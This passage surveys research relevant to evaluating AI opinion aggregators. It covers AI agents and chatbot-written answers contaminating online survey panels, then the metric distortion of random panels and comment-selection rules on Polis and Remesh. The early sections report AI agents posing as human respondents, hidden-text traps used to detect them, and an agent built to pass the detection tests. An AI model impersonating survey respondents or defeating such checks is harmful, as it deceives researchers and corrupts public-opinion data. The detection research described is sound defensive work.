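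Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this argument mixes up different problems. A person may use a language model to help with an answer, or may give an agent the link to a survey. Running agents that maintain accounts on a survey platform without human help is much harder, and Rothschild and colleagues argue that nobody has shown this happening on a large scale. (One of the five co-authors works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.) The distinction is useful because the measurements vary greatly depending on what they count.

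Using AI to help with written survey answers seems to be common. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34 per cent of participants on one large platform said they had used language models for open-ended questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) classified about 31 per cent of responses in studies after 2022 as AI-generated, using older studies to check for false positives. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that a participant used AI, but some answers included phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

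Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete the whole survey. They tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely did. One measured typing patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

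| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of the people who failed may simply have looked up answers or pasted text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that found much lower rates. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, and outsiders can't examine its detection tool. In both studies, Mechanical Turk was by far the worst source, so the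 choice of platform matters a great deal.

Agents bias an estimate more when their answers differ more from people's. If agents write a share a of the answers and say yes with frequency q, while people say yes with frequency p, the error is a(q − p). Suppose 60 per cent of people and 90 per cent of agents would say yes. If agents wrote 6 per cent of the answers, the error would be 1.8 points, and the survey could never be more accurate than a random sample of about 740 people, however many answers the researcher collected. If they wrote 41 per cent, the error would be 12 points and the limit would be a sample of about 16. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After they removed the flagged answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer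 clearly different from the in-person average.

Researchers have proposed many counter-measures, and Rilla and colleagues list the drawbacks of each. Asking participants not to use a language model helps somewhat, but in one task up to 24 per cent used one anyway. Researchers can block pasting, but participants can still show the screen to a chatbot. Spoken answers and live video interviews are harder to fake but cost more and intrude on privacy. Hidden instructions can expose AI agents, but agents may learn to ignore them. Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, suggest checks that exploit the limits of human reasoning instead of the weaknesses of AI. This seems promising, because a more capable model will not pass such a check unless it also fails where a human would.

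Keeping the tests secret also matters, because an expert who knew the ones Zhang and colleagues used built an agent that passed the four it tried to beat. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Fraud is therefore unprofitable for now, though cheaper models could change that. Westwood's suggestions include stricter identity checks and recruiting from address lists or voter files, 404 Media reported. Recruiting this way wouldn't stop a respondent from consulting a chatbot, but it would make it hard for one operator to enter a thousand agents.

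### Which samples are good enough

This difficulty arises when a baseline has to represent the public. It does not affect a baseline that draws comments at random from a consultation, because every comment is already in the file.

Such a baseline needs to be accurate enough for the comparison at hand. If a survey of n people has a bias of b, then roughly:

equivalent sample size = p(1 − p)/(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

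On a 60/40 question, a survey of 1,000 people with a bias of 4 points is about as accurate as a random sample of 130 people, and adding respondents could not raise that number above 150. The survey can easily show that an aggregator with an error of 15 points is doing badly, but not whether an aggregator with an error of 3 points is better than one with an error of 5 points.

A panel like the one Ipsos recruited by post is probably good enough for most comparisons with an AI aggregator. A citizens' assembly is a weaker measure of what the public already thinks, although its main purpose is to find out what people think after discussion. A paid online panel with demographic quotas isn't a random sample, and it is adequate only for rough comparisons on platforms where few respondents fail AI tests.

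Whichever sample they use, evaluators should report how many people they invited, how many took part, which quotas or weights they applied and how many answers they discarded as AI-written. They should also ask a few questions for which the public's true rate is known, such as vaccination or home ownership, and publish the sample's error on each. These errors give a rough estimate of b, although the bias on vaccination may differ from the bias on water policy. If no such question is available, evaluators can calculate how far the result would move if supporters were 1.2 or 1.8 times as likely as opponents to respond.

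## How well can a few randomly chosen people decide for everyone?

So far the random sample has only had to estimate a figure, such as the share of adults who have had a vaccine. A panel may also have to make a choice, such as between three sites for a reservoir. The harm its mistakes do then matters most, and picking a site that most people hate does far more harm than narrowly missing the best one.

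Theorists study this problem with a model called metric distortion, in which people and options are points in a space. The distance between a person and an option measures how bad it would be for that person if the option won. On a question about taxes, the space might be a line from low to high, and other questions may need more dimensions. The main restriction is the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The best option is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone.

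A method's distortion is the expected total cost of its choice divided by the total cost of the best option, for the arrangement of people and options that makes this ratio largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, while one with a distortion of 3 has an expected cost at most three times the lowest possible.

Opinions are not literally points on a map, and nobody could measure the distances between them if they were. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) answer in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that it doesn't matter which space is the true one, because a low-distortion rule has to choose reasonably well in every space that fits people's rankings. This guarantee still depends on the triangle inequality. The worst case has no fixed limit in the utility-based version of distortion, which researchers apply to preference training.

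### A panel of two

Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with ten people and three options. A lottery picks two of the ten, who choose the option with the lowest total cost for the two of them.

| Option | Total cost to all ten people | Cost relative to the best option | Chance that a random pair picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 2.59 | 38% |
| Second | 39 | 1 | 40% |
| Third | 49 | 1.26 | 22% |

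The expected total distance between the ten people and the chosen option is 64.6, or 1.66 times the total for the best option. Most of the excess comes from the first option, which is by far the worst for the whole group but suits a few people who are far from the others. One of them is 11 units from the best option, compared with an average of 3.9 for all ten people.

### Why equal chances limit the cost

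A ratio of 1.66 is well within a general limit. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if a panel of k people comes from a population of n, and everyone has the same chance of a seat, the distortion is at most:

3 − 2k/n

The proof is short. Call the best option for everyone B and the panel's choice W.

1. The panel members prefer W as a group, so W costs them no more in total than B would.
2. For anyone outside the panel, the triangle inequality limits the distance to W. It is at most the distance to B plus the distance from B to W.
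3. The distance from B to W is also limited. For each panel member, it is at most the member's distance to B plus the member's distance to W. Averaging over the panel and using step 1, it is at most twice the panel's average distance to B.
4. Adding up the costs for members and non-members, the total cost of W is at most the total cost of B plus 2(n − k) times the panel's average distance to B.
5. Because everyone has an equal chance of a seat, the panel's average distance to B is expected to equal the population's average distance. That average is the total cost of B divided by n.

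Substituting step 5 into step 4 gives an expected cost of at most 1 + 2(n − k)/n = 3 − 2k/n times the cost of B.

Only the last step assumes that everyone has an equal chance of selection, so we can calculate the effect of unequal chances. In the earlier example of an evenly split public, a proposal's supporters are 1.8 times as likely as its opponents to join an assembly, so a supporter's chance of a seat is about 1.29 times the average. The panel's expected distance to B can then be up to 1.29 times the population's average, which raises the limit from 3 to about 3.6. Moderate self-selection therefore weakens this guarantee but does not eliminate it.

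When k is 1, the panel's best option is its only member's favourite. The method is then random dictatorship, with a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n.

With a population of a million, the limit is 2.999998 for one person and 2.9999 for a panel of 50, so the other 49 people barely lower it. But the arrangement that pushes a panel's ratio up to the limit includes an option tailored to each possible panel. Each of these options is 3 units from the panel's members and 9 from everyone else, while a compromise is just over 3 units from everybody. Whichever panel the lottery draws picks its own option over the compromise. No real decision has that many options, and panels do much better when the list is shorter.

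### Panels chosen without a lottery

The guarantee is worse for a small panel fixed in advance, such as a standing advisory board. Suppose that b is 1 unit from everyone outside the panel and 3 units from its members, while a is slightly less than 3 units from the members and slightly less than 5 from everyone else. The panel picks a, even though everyone else is almost five times as far from a as from b. Caragiannis and colleagues use this example to show that no fixed panel can have a distortion much below 5 unless it is a sizeable part of the population. A fixed panel could match the 3 that a single random person guarantees only if it contained at least a quarter of the population.

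The advisory board in the example does worse than a random citizen because someone designed the options to exploit its membership, so the example doesn't show that boards usually do worse. A lottery protects against such exploitation because nobody drawing up the options knows who will be on the panel.

Giving everyone an equal chance of a seat does not guarantee a good panel, though. If a population is split evenly between two towns and a lottery seats everyone from one town and no one from the other, each person has a 50 per cent chance of a seat and the panel contains half the population, but its distortion can still be close to 2. The next result therefore requires a simple random sample.

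### How many people a panel needs

Suppose that there are m options, and we want the expected cost to be at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible. If ε is 0.1, for instance, the expected cost may be up to 10 per cent above the minimum. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a simple random sample is large enough if its size is of the order of:

(1/ε²) × ln(m/ε)

As with an opinion poll, the size of the population does not matter.

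This follows from comparing a bad option with the best one, where D is the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, each person's cost for the bad option minus their cost for the best one lies between −D and D. If the bad option costs at least 1 + ε/2 times as much as the best one, the average difference across the population is at least εD/5 in favour of the best option. The panel can wrongly choose the bad option only if its own average difference has the opposite sign. By sampling theory, the chance of that is at most e^(−2kε²/25). Extremely bad options need a separate argument. More options create more possible mistakes, but each becomes exponentially less likely as the panel grows, so the required panel size grows only with the logarithm of m.

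"Of the order of" conceals some large constants. The table gives the panel sizes that the proof actually requires.

| Guaranteed distortion | Panel size, 10 options | Panel size, 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 399 | 630 |
| 1.1 | 11,970 | 17,727 |

The panel has to be only about 50 to 60 per cent larger when there are a hundred times as many options. But a guarantee of 1.1 requires about 12,000 people even for ten options, far more than any citizens' assembly.

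These sizes are sufficient, but much smaller panels may be enough. For about ten million options and an ε of one-thirtieth, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that 50 people are too few, however they are chosen, while their formula for a sufficient panel gives about 276,000. The required size could be anywhere between the two.

Easy cases also need far fewer people. Suppose everyone in the earlier 60/40 question is located exactly at one of the two options. The total distance between people and the chosen option is then 1.5 times as large for the minority's option as for the majority's. A random panel of 51 chooses the minority's option about 7 times in 100, so its expected total distance is only about 3.5 per cent above the minimum, compared with 20 per cent for a single random person.

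A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the panel finds the option with the lowest total dissatisfaction among its members. They would have to compare how strongly each of them feels, report this honestly and not let the most talkative member decide. If they can only rank the options and count votes, the guarantee is much weaker. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, 2021) showed that a random sample of order m/ε² voters is then enough for a distortion of 3 + ε. Caragiannis and colleagues reduced the required number to the order of (1/ε²) × ln(m/ε), but the distortion is still about 3 with the best deterministic voting rule. Reducing the distortion from 3 to nearly 1 therefore depends on the panel's discussion revealing how much people care. The model also assumes that opinions stay fixed, whereas citizens' assemblies hear evidence partly so that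 members can change their minds.

### Unlucky panels

A randomly chosen panel can have low distortion on average and still occasionally make a disastrous choice. Suppose that 50 people in a population of a million want one option and everyone else wants another. A lottery for 50 seats could pick exactly those 50 people, and their choice would leave 19,999 times as many people without the option they want as the best choice would. The chance of drawing that panel is about 1 in 10²³⁵, which is negligible. Bad outcomes are a more realistic concern with smaller panels and larger minorities.

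A selection method called Fair Greedy Capture limits the damage from any panel it can draw. It places people in a space according to known characteristics, such as age and education, and works as follows:

1. Grow a circle around every person at the same speed until one circle contains n/k people. For a panel of 50 from a population of 1,000, that is 20 people.
2. Choose one of these people at random for the panel, and set the whole group aside.
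3. Repeat until fewer than n/k people are left.
4. Fill any remaining seats by lottery, with probabilities that give everyone the same overall chance.

Any large enough group of similar people will therefore have members on the panel. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, with at least three seats, even the worst panel Fair Greedy Capture can draw picks an option whose cost is at most 127 times that of the best one. This guarantee is weak, but with a simple random sample the worst-case ratio has no upper limit as the population grows. The true limit for Fair Greedy Capture may be much lower than 127. Its expected cost can come as close to the minimum as that of a simple random sample, though the proof requires larger panels, on the order of (1/ε³) × ln(m/ε).

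In tests on real survey data, Fair Greedy Capture did better than its guarantee. Caragiannis and colleagues used data on 32,561 people from a 1994 US population survey and 2,498 Austrians from the 2018 European Social Survey. They measured the distance between people by how much their characteristics differed, and used the people themselves as the options. As panels grew to 40 members, the average ratio approached 1 under both Fair Greedy Capture and simple random sampling, but it did so faster under Fair Greedy Capture, which also produced fewer very bad panels. In the US data, about 8 per cent of people had identical characteristics, and simple random samples sometimes included too few of them.

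These tests assume that people with similar characteristics want similar things. If that is false, Fair Greedy Capture has the same weakness as the quotas used with LEXIMIN.

### What goes wrong with one person

Random dictatorship is much more exposed to bad luck. Suppose options A and B are one unit apart and 99 of 100 people are exactly at A. The last person is almost halfway between the two but slightly prefers B. The total distance from everyone to A is 0.5, and the total distance to B is 99.5. Random dictatorship picks B one time in 100, which raises the expected total distance to 1.49. This is 2.98 times the minimum, which matches the upper limit of 3 − 2/n for 100 people. About two-thirds of the expected total comes from the 1% chance of choosing the person who is nearly indifferent.

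Drawing two more people removes almost all of this risk. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking two random people for their favourite options and letting a third random person choose between them. Each draw is from the full population, so the same person can be drawn more than once. In the example, B can win only if the one person who prefers it is drawn at least twice. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000, and the expected cost is only 6 per cent above the minimum.

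To capture this kind of risk, Fain and colleagues average the squared ratio of the chosen option's cost to the best option's, so very bad outcomes count heavily. With a referee, this average is at most 21, however many options there are. If nobody compares proposals, its worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of options, even if everyone in the population names a few favourites.

More people reduce the risk further. In *Concentration of Distortion*, Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020) considered a random panel whose members each propose their favourite option and then vote on the proposals. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in majority votes. With 19 members, the chance that the outcome is more than 34 times as bad for the whole group as the best option is at most about 1 in 1,000, and every two extra members at least halve this upper limit on the chance. They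 also simulated the method using 945 residents' votes on how to spend $600,000 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2015. Its outcomes were better on average than those of random dictatorship and varied less.

The second weakness of random dictatorship has nothing to do with luck. Imagine that each of 100 people has a pet project that nobody else likes, and that everyone's second choice is the same compromise. Each person is half a unit from the pet project, half a unit from the compromise, and 1.5 units from every other project. The compromise costs 50 in total and any pet project costs 149. Random dictatorship always picks a pet project, so the cost is always 2.98 times the minimum. Any two people who considered all the options would agree on the compromise. (If they voted only on their own favourites, they would miss it too.)

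Such compromises also matter in less contrived cases. Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, generated many thousands of elections and calculated the worst ratio consistent with the votes in each. The average was usually between 2 and 2.5 for all five rules they tested. When voters and options had random positions in a cube, random dictatorship did clearly worse than the other four rules, probably because it ignores all but first choices. When voters instead ranked the options at random, there was seldom a good compromise to miss, and random dictatorship did about as well as the others.

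The same weakness appeared in Spotify charts from 2017, with countries treated as voters and songs as options. In the first three months, one song was often very popular almost everywhere, and every rule except random dictatorship had a very low ratio.

Random dictatorship performs worse when voters make mistakes. The standard model assumes that people always name the option closest to them, but *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) allows for errors, with closer options more likely to be ranked first. Each distant option then has a small chance of being a voter's stated favourite, and these chances add up when there are many options. In one version of the model, the distortion of random dictatorship in large elections with m options is at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2, which is 6 for 101 options and 51 for 10,001. The Copeland rule, which picks the option that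 beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes, has a distortion of at most 2 in the same model, because individual errors largely cancel out in a majority vote. An AI aggregator that chooses among thousands of written comments may face this problem, since few participants will have read enough comments to know their true favourite.

### Why theorists still value random dictatorship

Random dictatorship still has the advantage of being strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, every strategy-proof rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers another is a random dictatorship. As Brandl (2015) explains in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, the only version that treats everybody equally gives each person the same chance of being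 chosen.

Both conditions are needed. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) sets out Gibbard's more general result, which also allows rules that restrict the outcome to two options. For example, a rule could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody would gain by lying, but everyone might prefer a third option to both. The theorem also assumes that people are never indifferent between options. Brandl shows that if people can be indifferent, no extension of random dictatorship keeps both properties.

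Fain, Goel and colleagues cite a proof that no strategy-proof rule, meaning one that gives people no reason to misstate their preferences, can have a distortion below 3 in general. Random dictatorship is therefore about as good as such a rule can be. A panel that looks for the option that is best for its own members can do better, but those members have a reason to exaggerate. For example, someone who slightly dislikes a reservoir site may call it unbearable.

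### Comparison with rules that use everyone's ballot

A random panel also has to be judged against methods that consult the whole population. Most research on metric distortion is about voting rules in which every voter ranks all the options.

No deterministic rule based on rankings can have a distortion below 3. Suppose that there are two voters, one who prefers A and one who prefers B, and that the rule picks B. If the first voter is exactly at A and the second is halfway between the options, the voters' total distance to B is three times their total distance to A. A coin flip would reduce the expected ratio to 2, and no rule based on rankings can guarantee a lower one in this example.

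The first deterministic rule to achieve 3 was found in 2020, and a simpler one, Plurality Veto, followed in 2022. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option with points wins.

Progress on randomised rules was slow until 2026. The first rule with a distortion clearly below 3 achieved 2.753, and that record stood for more than three years. Several groups then improved on it in quick succession, and the rule by Cai, Frank and colleagues reached 2.1248. No randomised rule can go below 2.1126, so any further improvement will be small. The main ideas in their analysis came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

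These newer rules choose a lottery over the options by solving a game. In the simplest version, two players each name an option, and a random voter decides which is better. A maximal lottery is one that no opponent can beat on average in this game, and it has a distortion of 3. In a harder version, the first player draws two options from a lottery, the challenger names one, and a random voter picks a favourite among the three. The best lottery for the first player has a distortion of 7/3.

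The voting rule can also protect against an unlucky draw. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that any option a maximal lottery can pick is, on average, less than 8.13 times as far from the voters as the best option. Random dictatorship has no such limit. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) report in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a suitable lottery over just two options always has a distortion below 3, though their proof guarantees only a minute improvement. If half the voters share a first choice, the bound drops to 7/3.

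| Method | Who takes part | What the method uses | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | One random person | A favourite | 3 |
| Random referee | Three random people | Two favourites and one comparison | 4.6 |
| Copeland | Everyone | Rankings | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | Everyone | Rankings | 3 |
| Best randomised rule | Everyone | Rankings | 2.12 |
| Random panel, 10 options | 399 random people | The panel's own best option | 1.5 |

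The table shows that worst-case distortion is a poor measure of risk. Random dictatorship has lower worst-case distortion than the random referee and Copeland, although a single unlucky draw can be ruinous. Beating random dictatorship is therefore an easy test for an AI aggregator, particularly when there are many options or an obvious compromise.

A panel of a few hundred is much harder to beat. With ten options, even a system that always found the best one could reduce the expected cost by at most a third compared with a random panel of 399. A system that reads only rankings cannot match the panel's guarantee, even with a ballot from everyone in the country. The panel's advantage comes from knowing how strongly its members feel, so most of that advantage would disappear if they only voted. An evaluator who uses a panel as the baseline should therefore let its members discuss the options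 and weigh the costs of each, and should include options that are nobody's favourite.

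## Do algorithms that choose comments beat a random choice?

On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write comments and vote on one another's. A discussion can produce 300 comments, but an official may read only five, so an algorithm chooses five to represent all the participants. A lottery could choose them instead. On Remesh, where nearly every participant writes one comment per question, this would be much the same as picking five participants at random and printing what they wrote.

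The usual score is the unrepresented share, the percentage of participants who approve none of the selected comments. This measure is lenient, because someone who approves one comment out of five counts as represented.

### How the platforms choose

Polis shows each participant one comment at a time, and the participant agrees, disagrees or passes. The software then groups people who vote alike and reports which comments unite or divide the groups. Few people vote on every comment, and chance already affects which ones they see. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, explains in *Comment Routing* that a weighted lottery chooses the comments. The lottery favours new comments, comments likely to produce consensus, and comments that help to place people in a group. Comments that people pass on come up less often, according to the organisation's *Semi Randomly*.

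*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) explains that Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates to find comments that unite the groups. If half of each of two groups approve a comment, it scores 0.25. A comment approved by 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other scores only 0.18, although it has more support overall if the groups are the same size. Remesh uses a similar score, based mainly on the group that likes the comment least.

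Organisers also influence the result. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Organisers write the opening comments and decide which later ones to accept, and Polis can report only two to five groups. Each round of grouping builds on the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the final groups from the published votes alone. A random choice of comments is easier to check, although it still draws from a pool that the organisers have shaped.

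Contributors to Community Notes on X rate short notes that add context to posts. The algorithm estimates where each rater and note falls on a spectrum of opinion, and publishes notes that raters at different points on it find helpful. Its purpose is to correct misleading posts, not to represent the raters, so the unrepresented share is the wrong score for it, and a random note would be a poor substitute for the one it selects.

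### Ten people and three comments

Suppose ten people are split into a camp of six and a camp of four. Each person writes one comment and approves every comment from their own camp and no others. Three of the ten comments have to represent the whole group.

Selection by engagement picks the comments with the most approvals. Comments from the larger camp have six approvals each and those from the smaller camp have four, so the larger camp gets all three places and 40 per cent of people are unrepresented.

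Choosing three comments at random does much better. There are 120 ways to draw three comments from ten. In 20 of them, all three come from the larger camp, which leaves 40 per cent of people unrepresented. In four, all three come from the smaller camp, which leaves 60 per cent unrepresented. The other 96 leave nobody out. On average, a random draw leaves 8.7 per cent unrepresented.

Bridging rules rank comments by their approval across opposed groups, often by the lowest approval rate in any group. In this example every comment scores zero because nobody approves of anything from the other camp, so the selection depends on how the rule breaks a ten-way tie. Diversity rules select comments that attract different votes. They measure the distance between two comments as the share of participants who vote differently on them, and are designed to keep every comment close to a selected one. Here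 the distance is 0 within a camp and 1 between camps, so a diversity rule picks comments from both.

Justified representation is a requirement for selecting k comments to represent n people. In every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same comment, at least one person must approve a selected comment. The reasoning in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) is that with k places to fill, every n/k people deserve one. In the example, n/k is 3.3, so the camp of four has a claim to a place.

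A simple algorithm called GreedyCC meets the requirement:

1. Look only at people who approve nothing selected so far, and find the comment that most of them approve.
2. If at least n/k of them approve it, select it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, fill the remaining places by another score or at random.

The table gives the average unrepresented share in the ten-person example, with GreedyCC filling any spare places at random.

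| Comments selected | Engagement | Random | GreedyCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| 3 | 40% | 9% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| 5 | 40% | 1% | 0% |

With one comment, engagement is the best possible rule, since the most approved comment leaves the fewest people out. With two comments, a group needs five members to claim a place, so the camp of four is too small and GreedyCC does no better than a lottery. With five, a lottery leaves almost nobody out. GreedyCC therefore clearly beats the lottery only at three comments, and beats it slightly at four.

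Justified representation is also a weak requirement. If 99 people split into eleven groups of nine, each united behind a different comment, every group is too small to claim one of ten places, so ten comments that nobody likes would pass. If five comments are selected in the ten-person example, the selection passes even if the camp of six gets only one of them and the camp of four gets the rest.

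The balanced form prevents such lopsided selections. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduced it for statements written by language models. Under this form, it must be possible to assign people to the selected comments in nearly equal numbers without assigning any n/k people who all approve some comment only to comments they don't approve. With five comments for ten people, each comment gets two people, so the camp of six must have three comments and the camp of four must have two. If the camp of four had only one, two of its members would be assigned to comments they don't approve. A lottery also gives the camps three and two comments on average, but only 48 per cent of draws produce exactly that split.

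### Why a lottery does well

The expected result of a lottery is easy to calculate. If a participant approves a share a of all comments, then k random comments will all miss that person with a probability of about:

(1 − a)^k

Five random comments have a 3 per cent chance of including none that a participant approves if that person approves half of the pool. The chance rises to 17 per cent for someone who approves 30 per cent of the pool, and to 59 per cent for someone who approves 10 per cent. Random selection therefore mainly leaves out people who approve very few comments. Averaging this chance over all participants gives the expected unrepresented share.

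Choosing comments by engagement goes wrong for a different reason. The same people may approve all of the most popular comments. One question in Revel and colleagues' data asked how to limit inappropriate protests. Of the eight comments with the most approvals, four called for police, including "More of a police presence" and "Police force to shut these down". The eight left 12 per cent of participants unrepresented. GreedyCC replaced one of the eight with "Crowd control; dialogue", and the unrepresented share fell to 1 per cent.

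Bridging can also do much worse than chance. Revel and colleagues construct an example with two groups of six people. Each group has one comment that all its members and nobody else approve, and three other comments appeal only to the same two people, one from each group. If three comments are needed, bridging picks those three and leaves ten of the 12 people unrepresented. Picking three at random would leave four unrepresented on average.

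### The Remesh benchmark

Hafid and colleagues made the most direct comparison with random selection. Their benchmark covers six questions from Remesh discussions about protests, with 105 to 307 participants per question. The participants were Americans chosen to be representative, and they also reported their political leaning. The rules for choosing comments were engagement, bridging, diversity, justified representation, its balanced form, and a new rule that adds a preference for dissimilar comments to the balanced form. Hafid and colleagues ran the random selection 100 times with different seeds. They also tried the language model GPT-4.1 mini, but left it out of the main results because it sometimes returned fewer comments than requested.

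They scored each selection in five ways:

- the unrepresented share of all participants;
- the median unrepresented share across political groups;
- consensus, which is high if at least one selected comment has substantial approval in every political group;
- the coverage gap, which is the distance from the most neglected comment to the nearest selected one;
- redundancy, the fraction of selected comments that largely repeat another.

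Hafid and colleagues also used random selection to classify the questions. They called a question consensual if five random comments left less than 5 per cent of participants unrepresented, and controversial if the comments left more than 20 per cent unrepresented. Four questions were consensual and two were controversial.

On the controversial questions, engagement represented participants about as well as random selection, or worse. Hafid and colleagues had chosen these questions because random selection did badly on them, so this is a poor result for engagement. Engagement also left the largest coverage gaps at most selection sizes. Bridging consistently beat engagement but usually trailed the representation rules. Those rules did best when the selection was small, and the new rule typically had the largest advantage at two or three comments. With somewhat larger selections, the diversity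 rule sometimes beat both justified representation and its balanced form. The representation rules scored about as well as engagement on consensus.

The label "controversial" may be misleading. By the formula above, a lottery does badly whenever people approve few comments. This can happen because people belong to hostile groups, but also because the comments are personal stories that others have no reason to endorse. One of the two questions asked how personal experience of protests had influenced people's views on the right to assemble.

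### Inferred votes and the UK replication

The Remesh results rest partly on predicted votes. Remesh's model estimates the probability that a person would approve each comment they did not vote on, and Hafid and colleagues counted a probability of at least one half as approval. If everyone in a group had a 60 per cent chance of approving a comment, the whole group would be counted as approving it. This can make groups look more uniform than they are, and engagement does worst when groups are uniform.

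To check this, Hafid and colleagues repeated the tests on data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, which had about 200 participants and nine policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants had discussed the questions in small groups and rated every opinion in their own group, so there were no missing votes to infer. The researchers used the 174 groups with exactly five members. They could not test bridging because the public data did not include political leanings.

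Engagement was the best rule for selecting one opinion, but the worst for selecting two or more, when even random selection beat it. Its success with one opinion follows from the arithmetic, as in the ten-person example, although Hafid and colleagues call it unexpected. The replication shows that inferred votes can't fully explain engagement's poor results. It is weaker evidence about large discussions, because a list of five opinions is short enough to read without an algorithm.

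Both tests were also offline, so no participants saw or reacted to the selections. Venkat's 2024 randomised trial, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, asked a nationally representative sample how well represented they felt. Participants felt better represented by a method based on social choice theory than by Polis's own method. The trial also tested a method from argumentation research, but it didn't test random selection, so it remains unclear whether people would feel any worse represented by random comments.

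### Eight chosen comments against five random ones

Revel and colleagues used the same Remesh data, including all six of the benchmark's questions, and selected eight comments per question. They had no random control, but Hafid and colleagues' sorting of the questions provides a rough one. The table combines the two studies. The text score comes from Perspective API, Google's software for rating comments, and measures qualities such as reasoning, respect and curiosity without using the votes.

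| Selection | Unrepresented, four consensual questions | Unrepresented, two controversial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight by engagement | 10–15% | 16% and 25% |
| Eight by bridging | 10–17% | 8% and 28% |
| Eight by text score | 1–5% | 6% and 3% |
| Eight by engagement, with justified representation | 0–4% | 1% and 8% |
| Five at random | Under 5% | Over 20% |

On the consensual questions, five random comments represented more people than eight comments chosen by engagement or bridging. The two teams cleaned the data slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

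The text score did well, which surprised Revel and colleagues because it ignored who approved which comments. It met the justified representation requirement on all ten questions they studied, while bridging met it on five and engagement on three. Ignoring the votes may have helped, because the score could not then fill every place with one camp's favourites. A lottery has the same advantage, and the text score did not clearly beat one on the consensual questions. On the controversial questions it probably did. If five random comments miss more than 20 per cent of people, the formula implies that eight will miss at least about 7 per cent, and the text score missed 6 and 3 per cent. It tended to choose longer and more substantial comments, which more people may like. However, Revel and colleagues warn that the model that inferred the votes may just have predicted more approval for longer texts.

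GreedyCC needed only one or two of the eight places to achieve justified representation and could fill the rest by popularity. Its selections therefore kept, on average, about 95 per cent of the approvals that choosing by engagement alone would have collected. However, *The Price of Justified Representation* (2021) shows that in the worst case the number of approvals can fall by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of places.

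A selection that meets the requirement is not necessarily better than a random one. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2021) proves that if people approve comments independently of one another and the population is large enough, almost every possible selection meets the requirement, so a random one probably will too. If people form distinct camps, there may be very few selections that meet it. An evaluator should therefore report how often random selections meet the requirement on the same data.

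### When most votes are missing

The representation rules require data on which participants approve which comments. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a Polis discussion on ride-sharing in Taiwan submitted 197 comments, but each person voted on only about 11 of them.

They show how missing votes can make an algorithm as unreliable as a random choice. Suppose that half of the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. The algorithm must choose two comments that together represent everyone, so it has to include comment 1. But each comment has 50 per cent approval, and if nobody has voted on more than one of the three, the algorithm can't detect that comments 2 and 3 have the same supporters. It can do no better than choose a random pair, which includes comment 1 two times in three.

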